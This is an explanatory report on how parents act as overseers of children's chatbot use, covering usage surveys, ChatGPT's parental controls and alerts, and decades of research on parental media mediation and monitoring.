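# Parents and other non-expert guardians as overseers of conversational AI

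## What it means to make a parent the overseer of a chatbot

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, and many of its users are children. Since 2025, OpenAI and its competitors have given parents a growing role in keeping those children safe. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025. In August 2026 it launched a set of protective settings for users aged 13 to 17, which the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes and tests. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children and media. Parents can now limit the hours in which a teenager uses ChatGPT, and OpenAI promises to message them if its software detects signs of a crisis.

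Few of the adults who receive such messages are prepared for them. In this report, a guardian is a parent or other adult who is responsible for a young user and has no training in AI or in judging clinical risk (how likely a person is to come to harm). The guardian layer is the part of a chatbot's safety arrangements that depends on a guardian seeing something and acting on it.

### How many children use chatbots, and how many parents know

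Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, found that 67% had used a chatbot, including 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds and 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds. A second survey of 1,211 children, which asked only about use in their free time, found 65%. The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, but 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used one, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

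British and Australian figures are higher. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. Of the children who go online, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months, according to *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an article by the Irish online-safety group Children of the Digital Age. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in early 2026 for *Talking to machines* and found that 78% had used an AI assistant and 8% an AI companion, a chatbot built to act as a friend, partner or character. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) cites a still higher figure, 90%, from the Jed Foundation, an American suicide-prevention charity. That figure is a poor guide to American children in general, because the 5,500 students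 in its sample attended 21 schools and districts already enrolled with the charity, according to *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Most of this use is for schoolwork and amusement. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 89% of AI users had used it for fun and 85% for schoolwork. It is harder to say how many children confide in a chatbot, because each survey asked a different group a different question. Ofcom found that 9% of child users turned to chatbots for company or someone to talk to. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 American teenagers for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025 and found that 12% had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot. In Common Sense Media's survey, 37% of AI users had discussed feelings or personal problems, or nearly a third of all the children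 surveyed. Wording probably explains much of the spread. A girl who asks ChatGPT why her friend has gone quiet is discussing a personal problem, but as Children of the Digital Age points out, she may not think of it as companionship.

Only 5% of children in Common Sense Media's survey would take a personal problem to a chatbot first. But the share was 16% among those who rated their own happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, and these are the children a guardian would most want to hear about.

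Parents know about only part of this use. In *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, while 51% of parents said their teenager did and about three in ten parents were unsure. The gap looks wider among younger children in France. *French kids use AI far more than their parents think, survey finds* (Euronews, 2026) reports a YouGov poll in which 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT every week, but only 26% of parents realized it. In the same poll, 42% of parents felt they had no support at all in guiding their children's use, according to *French parents underestimate children's AI use, survey finds* (The News International, 2026).

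Parents who know that their child uses a chatbot may not know what the child says to it. *Exploring Parent-Child Perceptions on Safety in Generative AI* (Yu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with 13 parents and seven teenagers and on several hundred Reddit posts. Parents thought teenagers used chatbots for homework and experiments, while teenagers described them as friends and confidants. The study is small and, for this technology, old, but larger surveys since then also suggest that parents often don't know how their children use chatbots. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and that 63% of those had told nobody. The share seeking such advice was 13.1% a year earlier, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents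 and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). In Common Sense Media's survey, 17% of chatbot users had met something they felt was not OK or not meant for their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult.

Only 18% of the parents McClain and colleagues surveyed would be comfortable with a teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot, which may give teenagers a reason to keep quiet about it. Just over half of the parents ever talked with their teenager about chatbots. Pew Research Center's *What parents say about their teen's uses of social media*, which drew on the same families, reports that 85% talked with their teenager about social media.

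### Controls, reports and alerts

Parental controls, one of three instruments companies give guardians, are settings that let a guardian limit features, content or hours of use. ChatGPT's Quiet Hours shut the service at times a parent chooses, and its Study Hours make new chats open in a tutoring mode that offers hints before answers. Other companies' controls mostly just turn a chatbot on or off. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including Google's Family Link, which turns Gemini on or off, and Microsoft's Family Safety, which can block Copilot. Children can get around some controls. When the Youth AI Safety Institute tried Study Hours, its testers left the tutoring mode by deleting a short prefix from the message box, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment they gave it.

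A conversation report is a list of topics, a summary or a set of usage figures that the company sends to a guardian in place of the full chat. An alert is a message the company sends when its software classifies a chat as showing serious risk. ChatGPT's alerts arrive by email, text message or push notification, and cover suicide, self-harm, violence and, since August 2026, eating disorders. Most controls, reports and alerts require the child's account to be linked to a guardian's, so the guardian needs an account too.

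Driscoll and colleagues showed 24 parents a dozen invented exchanges between a child and a chatbot, and most of the parents wanted a real-time alert when a child raised a sensitive or worrying topic. Their worries were often about mild exchanges. In one, a child asks about climbing onto the roof to see the stars better and gets an answer that sounds helpful but undercuts the parent's own approach to safety. Software that screens for suicide and violence would not flag this exchange, so a parent who turns on alerts may expect much more than the company has offered.

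Safeguards inside the model, or built closely around it, are separate from guardian oversight because they work whether or not a parent is paying attention. ChatGPT's teen accounts have a filter for sensitive content that the teenager cannot turn off, and OpenAI's rules for the model forbid romantic language with minors. A teenager with no linked account still gets both, but no alert can go to anyone. Company reviewers, the staff who read conversations flagged by software, are also separate from guardian oversight. They can be trained and may see hundreds of cases, but they know only what is on the screen and can't check on the child in person. The argument for involving guardians rests largely on the fact that they can, and that they usually know the child well, even though they may never have seen a case before.

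### What parents did before the instruments

Researchers use the term parental mediation for whatever parents do to regulate, discuss or share their children's media use, and they divide it into a few strategies. Restrictive mediation means rules and limits on time or content: a father tells his daughter that she may use ChatGPT for homework but not after nine in the evening. If he has Family Link enforce the rule, Driscoll and colleagues would class it as restrictive technical mediation. Active mediation is talking with the child about what the child sees or does. A mother might ask what the chatbot told her son about his rash, and explain that it can be confidently wrong. (Only 35% of the children in Common Sense Media's survey knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones.)

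Co-use means that a parent and child use the medium together, for example by sitting down with Gemini to plan a birthday party. Researchers who study television call this co-viewing. Monitoring means checking what the child does, during or after use, for example by reading the chat history on a shared account. Disclosure is what the child tells the parent unprompted, such as a remark at dinner that a chatbot said something creepy.

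The parents whom Yu and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 had no controls built for chatbots, so they shared accounts, checked histories, talked with their children and agreed on rules. Newer tools partly automate restriction through controls and monitoring through reports and alerts, but talking with the child is still up to the parent.

### Six links in a chain

An alert protects a child only if six things happen in order: the family switches the tool on, the system detects the problem, the message arrives in time, the guardian understands it, the guardian responds, and the response helps. The share of cases in which the child is protected is the product of the six steps' success rates, each measured among the cases that passed the previous step.

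Suppose that 1,000 teenagers each have a conversation in which a guardian's help would matter. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the effect.

| Link | Invented share | Teenagers remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The family has switched alerts on | 50% | 500 |
| The system detects the problem | 70% | 350 |
| The message arrives in time | 80% | 280 |
| The guardian understands it | 80% | 224 |
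| The guardian responds | 80% | 179 |
| The response helps | 70% | 125 |

Each link holds at least half the time, but the chain helps only one teenager in eight. Perfect detection alone would raise the number helped from 125 to 179, and universal use of the tool alone would raise it to about 250. To help half of the thousand, each of the six links would have to hold about 89% of the time.

Some of the invented shares may be too high. A family can link only an account that exists, and Common Sense Media notes that children can use ChatGPT without signing up. ChatGPT's terms exclude children under 13, so they have no legitimate account to link. On detection, the Youth AI Safety Institute held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alert, though some of the accounts had been linked for less than the roughly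 three hours that OpenAI says the feature needs. The last step can even do harm. One of the institute's invented test characters is a 14-year-old who lives with an abusive father, and a message to him could put her in more danger.

Multiplying averages from separate surveys could give a misleading result, because the parents who link accounts may also be the ones who respond well, and their children may need the alerts least. The calculation also doesn't fit every tool. Quiet Hours require no detection or reading, while a conversation report leaves much of the detection to the guardian. Some teenagers who drop out of the table may still get help, either from a crisis line the chatbot suggests or from a friend who notices.

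### Reading the evidence

The detection rate is the share of dangerous cases that trigger an alert, 70% in the table. Precision is the share of alerts that concern a dangerous case, and it can be low even when the detection rate is high, because danger is rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 500 of 100,000 teenagers with linked accounts are in danger. A system that catches 350 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,500 sends alerts about 1,345 teenagers, only 26% of whom are in danger. The parents of the other 995 are frightened needlessly and may take the next alert less seriously.

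Research on parents more often reports a correlation (*r*), which measures on a scale from -1 to 1 how closely two things vary together. Zero means no straight-line relationship, and 0.1 is small. If the strictness of parents' rules and the length of children's sleep correlated at 0.1, differences in strictness would statistically account for about 1% of the variation in sleep.

Even a large correlation would not show that the rules had any effect. Surveys of chatbot use have the same problem. In Common Sense Media's data, 54% of children who use AI daily feel lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who use it less than once a month or never. AI use may make children lonely, lonely children may seek out AI, or something else may cause both, and the organization states that a single survey cannot settle which. Kayla Anderson, who leads research at the Jed Foundation, gave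 NPR the same caution about its finding that students who turn to AI in distress report worse mental health.

The effects of supervision are at least as hard to judge. A parent who installs controls after finding a frightening chat adds a troubled child to the supervised group, which makes supervision look harmful. Bias can also make supervision look more helpful than it is. In McClain and colleagues' survey, 43% of parents in households earning under $30,000 had talked with their teenager about chatbots, against 56% in higher-income households. If the teenagers whose parents talk to them are doing better, higher income may be part of the reason. Researchers can adjust for income, but not for everything that makes some families talk more than others. Following the same families over several years helps to show whether the supervision or the trouble came first. The strongest evidence comes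 from experiments that randomly assign families to get a tool or advice, because the group that supervises more as a result should otherwise be like the other group on average.

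## Parents, television and games: which supervision strategies changed outcomes

Research on how parents supervise media began with television. It bears on the last two links in the chain, whether a guardian responds and whether the response helps. A father who finds his son absorbed in a violent cartoon can forbid it, talk to him about it, or watch it with him. A father who finds a worrying chatbot conversation has much the same choices, but far less research to guide him.

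### The television years

Two studies from 1999 gave the field much of its vocabulary. In *Developing a scale to assess three styles of television mediation*, Valkenburg, Krcmar and colleagues (1999) interviewed 519 Dutch parents by telephone and found three groups of supervising habits that tended to occur together: restriction, active mediation and co-viewing.

Nathanson (1999), in *Identifying and explaining the relationship between parental mediation and children's aggression*, surveyed 394 parents and children in the second to sixth grades, roughly ages 7 to 12. Children whose parents restricted violent television or talked with them about it were less inclined to aggression. Those whose parents watched it with them showed more of the aggressive tendencies that television provokes. The data also suggested that rules and discussion might work by making violent programs less important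 or less absorbing to children, since children who saw the programs that way were less aggressive.

Parents' comments about a program matter too. In *Parental Mediation of Media Effects*, an encyclopedia entry, Nathanson separates critical comments from approving and neutral ones, and cites a survey in which children became less critical of television when their parents spoke well of it. Watching with a child in silence may have a similar effect, because the child may take the parent's presence as approval. Nathanson also mentions some evidence that very strict restriction backfires, perhaps because it frustrates children.

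### Experiments with adult comments

*Reducing the aggression-promoting effect of violent cartoons by increasing children's fictional involvement* (Nathanson and Cantor, 2000) reports an experiment with 351 children that tested whether an adult's guidance itself makes a difference. Some children watched a violent cartoon without guidance, while others were encouraged to think about how the victim felt. Boys who watched without guidance were more prone to aggression afterward than boys in a control group, but boys who had thought about the victim were not. Girls showed no change in either case.

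That is a good result for a very small intervention, but it concerns children's inclinations after one cartoon. Other experiments had more mixed results, according to *A matter of style?* (Fikkers, Piotrowski and Valkenburg, 2017). In a 1973 experiment, an adult's comments reduced aggression in 10-year-olds but not in 5-year-olds. Comments worked only for boys in a 1985 experiment, and did not reduce aggressive behavior at all in a 2004 experiment by Nathanson. Several studies did find that comments changed what children thought of violence on screen. Cantor and Wilson (2003), in *Media and Violence*, concluded that comments before or during viewing can help "under some circumstances".

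The most awkward result for parents comes from a 1968 experiment, in which an adult's comments reduced children's aggression only while that adult was still in the room. Most children use a chatbot alone, so this limit matters. But Nathanson's entry describes a 1997 survey in which children whose parents criticized television were less likely to learn aggression from it, even when the parents were absent. The experiment is better at isolating a cause, but the survey may reflect years of conversation, which a laboratory session can't reproduce. *Influence of Media Violence on Youth*, a 2003 review, described the research on interventions as sparse and concluded that parental mediation was likely to help and that media literacy lessons did not work by themselves.

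### From television to the internet

*Parental Mediation of Children's Internet Use* (Livingstone and Helsper, 2008) uses an early 2004 survey of 1,511 British children and teenagers and 906 parents, and analyzes the answers of the 12- to 17-year-olds who went online every week. Parents had adapted the ways they supervised television. Talking and watching together had merged into one strategy, probably because a parent who sits beside a child at a keyboard is likely to comment. Restriction had split into two strategies, blocking software and bans on activities such as email, chat rooms, instant messaging and downloading. Parents had also added a new strategy, checking what the child had done online. Among parents, 64% talked with their child about the internet, 30% checked which sites the child had visited and 17% read the child's email.

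These efforts explained little about which teenagers encountered risks online. Livingstone and Helsper's list of risks ranged from seeing pornography by accident to meeting an online contact in person. Teenagers' age, gender, online skills and frequency of use accounted for 28% of the variation in how many of these risks they had encountered. The total amount of parental mediation added at most 1%. When the researchers looked at each strategy separately, only the bans on email, messaging and similar activities predicted lower risk. Talking and sitting together did not, nor did checking up afterward. The bans also cut teenagers off from their friends.

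Talking was associated with better outcomes in a much larger survey, EU Kids Online's *How can parents support children's internet safety?* (2012), which covers 25,142 children aged 9 to 16 in 25 countries. Active mediation, which includes talking with children about their internet use, was associated with lower risk, less harm and more skills. Restriction was associated with fewer risks but also with fewer skills and opportunities. Both surveys point to this trade-off, which suggests that restriction protects children partly by limiting what they do.

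Social media added more strategies to the list. For *Development and validation of a parental social media mediation scale*, researchers in Singapore held focus groups and then surveyed 1,424 children and 1,206 parents. Besides talk and rules, they identified two kinds of monitoring, "authoritarian surveillance" and "non-intrusive inspection". A parent could use a conversation report from an AI company for either. A separate line of Swedish research examines whether monitoring tells parents much that their children would not have told them anyway.

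### How large the effects are

*Does Parental Mediation of Media Influence Child Outcomes?* (Collier, Coyne and colleagues, 2016) averages the results of a total of 57 studies in three meta-analyses, one each for restriction, active mediation and co-viewing. The outcomes examined were media use, aggression, substance use and sexual behavior.

Restriction had an overall correlation of -0.06 with these outcomes, meaning that children with more rules had slightly less of them. The correlation for co-viewing was positive (0.09), perhaps partly because media use is one of the outcomes and time spent co-viewing counts as media use. Active mediation had no significant correlation overall, but it was associated with less aggression (-0.08), less sexual behavior (-0.06) and less substance use (-0.11). In Collier (2015), an earlier thesis under the same title that drew on 69 studies, the overall correlation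 for active mediation was 0.01.

The table below converts these correlations into numbers of children. Imagine 1,000 children whose parents use a strategy more than the typical parent does. If the strategy had no relationship with the outcome, 500 of them would fall below the midpoint for that outcome. (The calculation assumes that both measures follow a bell curve.)

| Strategy and outcome | Correlation | Variation accounted for | Children below the midpoint, of 1,000 |
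|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction, all outcomes | -0.06 | 0.4% | 519 |
| Active mediation, aggression | -0.08 | 0.6% | 525 |
| Active mediation, sexual behavior | -0.06 | 0.4% | 519 |
| Active mediation, substance use | -0.11 | 1.2% | 535 |
| Co-viewing, all outcomes | 0.09 | 0.8% | 471 |

With differences like these, a mother could not tell from her own children whether her rules had worked. If she sets more rules than her neighbor, she has a 52% chance, rather than 50%, of having a child who is less aggressive than most.

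The same correlation can matter across a population. Suppose that 100,000 of a million children are seriously aggressive, and that the -0.06 correlation arises entirely because rules reduce aggression. About 9.2% of children in the stricter half of families would then be seriously aggressive, against 10.8% in the more lenient half. If the lenient parents became as strict as the others, there would be about 8,000 fewer such children, which would be worthwhile if the added strictness put little burden on families.

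The correlations are small partly because media use is itself only weakly related to how children behave. Eirich (2021) combined 64 studies of 85,225 children and found a correlation of 0.12 between screen time and problems such as aggression and hyperactivity, and 0.07 for problems such as anxiety and depression. If rules had a correlation of -0.3 with screen time and worked only by reducing it, their expected correlation with aggression and hyperactivity would be about -0.04 (-0.3 × 0.12). Supervision might do more where the danger is greater. A chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts is a far more direct hazard than an extra hour of cartoons, but these averages don't measure how well parents handle such hazards.

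### Later reviews of surveys

Since Collier and colleagues, much of the research has turned to problematic use, which resembles an addiction in that the child loses control over it and has withdrawal symptoms when offline. This research has found little that parents can rely on. A 2023 meta-analysis of 41 studies, with 47,264 children and young people, found no significant relationship overall between restriction and problematic media use. *Linking parental mediation practices to adolescents' problematic online screen use* (2019), a review of research on internet use and gaming, found no type of mediation that was consistently associated with more or less problematic use, though children whose parents did nothing tended to have more of it.

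*Parenting and Problematic Social Media Use*, another review, found that parents' affection and responsiveness were linked to fewer problems more consistently than any internet-specific practice was. Parents who looked at their own phones while with their children tended to have children with more problems.

*Meta-Analysis of the Associations between Digital Parenting and Children’s Positive Digital Well-being*, presented in April 2026, is the largest of these syntheses and combines 639 results from 88 studies. It covers benefits rather than harms. Positive mediation had a stronger relationship with children's digital well-being than negative mediation or co-use did. This fits the EU Kids Online survey, in which the more encouraging strategy was associated with both more skills and less harm. The meta-analysis is weaker evidence that encouragement prevents harm, because a child can be skilled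 and contented online and still encounter something dangerous.

### What trials add

Experiments on co-use produced different results from the television surveys, partly because they measured something else. Taylor, Sala and colleagues (2024), in *Does adult-child co-use during digital media use improve children's learning*, combined 17 experiments, with 1,288 participants, that compared children up to the age of 6 using media with and without an adult. The children with an adult learned slightly more, by 0.2 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.34). This means that about 58% of them learned more than the average child without an adult.

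The samples were small, and Taylor and colleagues could not identify which kinds of co-use helped most. A gain in vocabulary also doesn't show that an adult can keep a child safe. But the experiments suggest that the positive correlation for co-viewing in Collier and colleagues' analysis is not a reason for parents to stop watching with their children. Surveys don't always distinguish adults who explain what is on the screen from those who watch in silence.

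Other trials test whether parents can learn to supervise better. Zgambo, Anyango and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Digital Safety Interventions on Parental Practices*, reviewed 11 studies of programs that teach parents about digital safety. Parents generally knew more afterward. In five randomized trials, their children's screen time fell by 0.47 standard deviations compared with families who had no training or were waiting for it. If that average effect held everywhere, about 68% of children in trained families would use screens less than the average child in the other families.

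The confidence interval for the average runs from 0.08 to 0.85, and about 88% of the variation between the trials' results reflects real differences between them rather than chance. Some programs may therefore work well and others hardly at all. Of the six randomized studies that Zgambo and colleagues assessed, only two clearly concealed which group the next family would join, and only two clearly kept the people measuring the outcomes from knowing who had been trained. Parents who have just taken a course on screen time may also underreport it.

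Zgambo and colleagues also combined three non-randomized studies and reported an average effect of 1.90. The confidence interval runs from -4.36 to 8.16, so these studies are compatible with a very large benefit, a very large harm or no effect, and they add no support to the randomized trials.

Most of the programs' outcomes concerned screen time or bullying, and Zgambo and colleagues call for research on other risks. The trials show that ordinary parents can learn to get a child off a tablet, a change that anyone can see and count. They did not test the different skill of recognizing that a child's chats about tiredness are really about despair.

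### Why the studies disagree

Parents often act because something has already gone wrong. In Livingstone and Helsper's survey, teenagers whose parents said they had banned giving out personal information were slightly more likely to have given it out. The researchers suggest that some parents imposed the ban after finding out. *Parenting and Problematic Social Media Use* found across many studies that rules set in advance were associated with fewer problems, while restrictions imposed in reaction were associated with more. Averaging the two together can show almost no effect even if the early rules help.

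Geurts, Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Parental Internet-Specific Rules and the Onset of Adolescents’ Problematic Social Media Use*, surveyed 315 Dutch adolescents and their parents four times between April 2020 and January 2022. They asked about rules at the start and then looked for the onset of symptoms, so parents' reactions to an existing problem were much less likely to distort the result. Strict rules still made no difference on average. The odds of developing symptoms were 0.96 times as high with stricter rules (1 means no effect), with a confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.54. The study could therefore have missed a moderate benefit or harm, but it gives no sign that parents' reactions had masked a large benefit.

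Worsening symptoms can also lead parents to set fewer rules. Geurts and colleagues describe an earlier study in which this happened over time, as if the parents had given up. In a survey, that would make rules look more protective than they are.

It also matters whom researchers ask. Livingstone and Helsper correlated nine online activities with a ban on each, first using the parent's word that the ban existed and then the child's. Some of the results were far apart:

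| Activity | Ban reported by parent | Ban reported by child |
|---|---|---|
| Email | -0.25 | -0.27 |
| Chat rooms | -0.23 | -0.31 |
| Buying things | -0.01 | -0.32 |
| Filling out quizzes | -0.04 | -0.19 |
| Giving out personal information | 0.11 | -0.18 |

Livingstone and Helsper reasonably conclude that a rule matters more if the child knows it exists. But when the same person reports both the rule and the behavior, part of the correlation may also come from a wish to be consistent. A teenager who has just told an interviewer that she is not allowed to shop online may be reluctant to add that she does. Eirich likewise found larger correlations between screen time and behavior problems when children reported the screen time than when parents did.

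Age explains more of the disagreement than anything else Geurts and colleagues tested. Stricter rules were linked to a lower chance of developing symptoms among children younger than about 12.3, and a higher chance among those older than about 15.7. Both results were barely statistically significant, and the researchers collected the data during the pandemic, when many children were at home and online more than usual. Even so, two earlier meta-analyses that Geurts and colleagues cite found a similar pattern. One linked restriction to lower levels of problematic media use among children but not among adolescents, and the other linked it to higher levels of problematic internet use among older adolescents.

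Rules seemed to protect only children too young to have a ChatGPT account, which is an uncomfortable finding for AI companies because their parental controls are mostly for teenagers. Older teenagers may see rules about their media as an intrusion and resist them, or parents may be strict with a 16-year-old because they already sense trouble. However, the 2026 analysis of digital well-being found that age made no difference to its results. That analysis measured benefits and included other strategies besides rules.

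The last explanation is that how parents apply a rule matters more than the rule itself. The questionnaire in *Developing and validating the Perceived Parental Media Mediation Scale* (Valkenburg, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes three styles. An autonomy-supporting parent gives reasons and takes the child's view seriously. A controlling parent gets angry if the child objects. An inconsistent parent says no and later gives in.

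Fikkers and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 1,029 Dutch children aged 10 to 14 and surveyed most of them again a year later. The initial results seemed to support the idea well. Children whose parents explained restrictions spent less time with violent media (-0.32) and were less aggressive (-0.17). Children whose parents were inconsistent spent more time with violent media (0.26) and were more aggressive (0.22). Controlling restriction was unrelated to time spent on violent media but was associated with slightly more aggression (0.15).

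A year later, none of the three styles predicted a change in children's exposure to violent media or, through that exposure, in their aggression. Reasonable parents may tend to have reasonable children. There may also have been little for the rules to prevent, since exposure to violent media did not predict a change in aggression either. Fikkers and colleagues suggest that a year may be too long a gap, because families renegotiate their rules as children grow up. The children who dropped out had also reported more violent media and more aggression at the start, so the study lost some of those for whom rules might have mattered most.

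Geurts and colleagues surveyed families every six months and found something similar. Rules worked no better when adolescents had helped to set them, and no better in warm families. However, they cite a longitudinal study in which limits combined with a warm, autonomy-supporting style predicted fewer symptoms of problematic use than limits without that style. There is little longitudinal evidence that explaining rules makes them work, but explaining them is still sensible because it takes almost no effort and nobody has found that it does harm.

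Talking with children about media, known as active mediation, has not done much better over time. In Fikkers and colleagues' study, it did not weaken the link between violent media and aggression in either year, whichever style parents used. But they cite one longitudinal study in which active mediation was associated with less aggression later, apparently through greater sympathy and self-control. The same study found no relationship between restriction and aggression two years later.

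### The strategies ranked by strength of evidence

This ranking reflects how well the research supports each strategy, which is not the same as how much the strategy could achieve.

1. Using media with a child under about 6 and helping the child to understand it. Seventeen experiments agree on average, though the gain is small and concerns learning, not safety.
2. Cutting screen time after training for parents. The evidence comes from randomized trials, but their results vary widely and several of them are weak.
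3. Talking critically about content. Experiments show that it can change what children think of media violence. Its effect on behavior comes and goes with the child's age and gender.
4. Setting rules before there is a problem, for children up to about 12. The support comes from surveys and a longitudinal study of 315 adolescents.
5. Explaining rules instead of imposing them. The correlations are among the largest in this field, but they have mostly failed to predict what happens later.
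6. Tightening the rules for teenagers of 16 or older. The little evidence there is suggests no benefit, and possibly some harm.
7. Watching together in silence. In surveys it goes with slightly worse outcomes, and if the content is harmful the child may take the parent's silence for approval.

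## The Swedish monitoring studies: where parents' knowledge comes from

Parents need some idea of what their child is doing to set a sensible rule or start a useful conversation. AI companies offer conversation reports and alerts to help them find out. In 2000, Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr, two psychologists working in Sweden, questioned whether parents' knowledge of their children's lives comes from watching them.

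### A scale that measured something else

In the 1990s many researchers believed that monitoring kept teenagers out of trouble. They used "monitoring" to mean parents' efforts to find out where their children were, with whom, and what they were doing. A father who learned that his son's new friends were shoplifting could punish the boy or keep him away from them. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall (2024), in *A Historical Overview of the Field*, report that the World Health Organization put questions about monitoring into its assessments of child development, and that television advertisements asked parents whether they knew where their children were at ten o'clock at night.

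The evidence was weaker than it looked because most of the studies had not measured what parents did. Researchers usually asked teenagers how much their parents knew about their friends and free time, and counted a high score as good monitoring. But a mother who checked whether her daughter had gone to the cinema would get the same score as one whose daughter simply told her.

### Disclosure, questions and rules

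Stattin and Kerr's *Parental Monitoring: A Reinterpretation* (2000) distinguished parents' knowledge from three possible sources of it: disclosure by the child, solicitation (asking the child or the child's friends), and control (rules that require the child to keep the parents informed, for example by saying where she is going before she leaves the house).

The researchers surveyed 14-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents. *Candid, not monitored children run less risk of becoming delinquent* (2001), a summary of the work in a Swedish medical journal, reports that parents' knowledge came mainly from children's disclosure. Of the three sources, disclosure was also the most closely linked to breaking fewer norms and having less contact with the police. The results were the same for boys and girls, for children who were already misbehaving and those who weren't, and whether the researchers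 used the parents' answers or the children's.

Children who felt controlled tended to be doing worse, and parents' control through rules was associated with good adjustment only after the researchers statistically accounted for that feeling. Rules may therefore help children who accept them but do little for those who resent them.

Kerr and Stattin described the disclosure they measured as voluntary, but Tilton-Weaver and Marshall point out that only one question in the measure was about the child's willingness to tell. Others were about whether the child kept secrets or hid things from the parents. A child who hides little may still say nothing until a parent asks, so the study did not separate telling from asking as cleanly as its conclusion suggests.

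Later studies mostly found the same order. *Do Parenting Practices and Child Disclosure Predict Parental Knowledge?* (Liu, Chen and Brown, 2019) combined 32 studies of adolescents published since 2000. Most collected all their data at one time, but six followed families over time. The table gives the average correlation of each source with parents' knowledge. It includes parental warmth (affection and support), which is more a condition that may make children willing to talk than a way of finding things out.

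| Source of knowledge | Correlation, data from one time | Correlation, data over time |
|---|---|---|
| Child's disclosure | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Parents' rules | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Parents' questions | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Parents' warmth | 0.47 | 0.44 (one study) |

These correlations are large by the standards of research on parents and media. Over time, disclosure accounts for about 17% of the variation in parents' knowledge and questions for about 4%. But the right-hand column includes so few studies that the differences between the four sources in that column are not statistically significant.

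The correlation between rules and parents' knowledge also depended on who judged that knowledge. It was 0.47 when adolescents did and 0.22 when parents did. Teenagers with strict parents may overestimate how much their parents know.

### Following families over time

In 2010 Kerr and Stattin, with William Burk, published a longitudinal study of whether parents' efforts or children's problems came first. Kapetanovic, Bohlin and colleagues (2017) summarize its findings in *Structural relations between sources of parental knowledge, feelings of being overly controlled*: disclosure was again the best predictor of what parents knew, and parents' own efforts added little or nothing. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, the Swedish research foundation that funded the project, published a report on it, *Bortom föräldraskap* ("Beyond parenting"), which concludes that parents' behavior was better understood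 as a reaction to adolescents' problems than as a cause of them.

Parents do not always become stricter when their children have problems. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe a Dutch study of children from 13 to 16 in which parents relaxed their control as the children became more delinquent and disclosed less. This resembles the finding about the parents who set fewer rules as their children's problems with social media got worse.

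Asking children more questions does not seem to make them more forthcoming in the long run. *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control*, which covers several countries, found that adolescents whose parents asked more also told them more at the time. But asking did not predict later disclosure once the researchers controlled for earlier disclosure and other parenting practices.

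Parents' knowledge may still be valuable. *A Longitudinal Examination of the Bidirectional Associations Among Perceived Parenting Behaviors* (2011) followed 2,941 high school students from grade 9 to grade 12 and found that parents' knowledge and students' problem behavior each predicted the other. If knowledge does protect children, a company that could give parents more of it would help them, provided that the child did not respond by saying less.

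### When children feel spied on

Studies of privacy invasion test whether children respond that way. *I still haven't found what I'm looking for* (2013), by the psychologist Skyler Hawk and colleagues, followed 497 Dutch adolescents and both of their parents for three years, starting when the children were about 13. If children felt that their parents invaded their privacy, the parents reported knowing less about them a year later.

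The researchers found that children who felt invaded became more secretive, their mothers noticed the secrecy, and the mothers then reported knowing less. Fathers also reported knowing less, but the children's secrecy did not explain it. In Nautilus' *Parents Shouldn't Spy on Their Kids*, Hawk says of highly intrusive parents that "it is ultimately going to backfire on them".

That advice goes somewhat beyond the data. The study measured how invaded the child felt, but not whether a parent had secretly read a diary or a phone. A child may feel invaded by a parent who only asks a lot of questions, and may not feel invaded by one who snoops without getting caught. The parents also rated their own knowledge. A mother who notices that her son has become secretive may lose confidence in what she knows, even if she knows as much as before.

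Researchers also disagree about cause and effect. In *Adolescent Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Adolescent Secrecy*, Dietvorst, Hiemstra and colleagues surveyed 244 Dutch adolescents three times, three months apart. They asked the adolescents whether their parents were always nosing into their business, and whether they kept secrets about school and free time. A conventional analysis was consistent with Hawk's, with perceived privacy invasion predicting slightly more secrecy three months later (0.11).

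But that analysis mixes stable differences between families with changes within them. Some children are always more secretive than others, and some parents are always nosier, so the two may go together without either changing the other. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore compared each child with that child's own usual level. Children's usual levels of secrecy and of feeling invaded were strongly correlated (0.65), but a child who felt more invaded than usual did not become significantly more secretive afterward. A child who was more secretive than usual later felt less invaded (-0.39 and -0.27 over the two intervals). For example, a girl who stops mentioning her boyfriend may get fewer questions about him.

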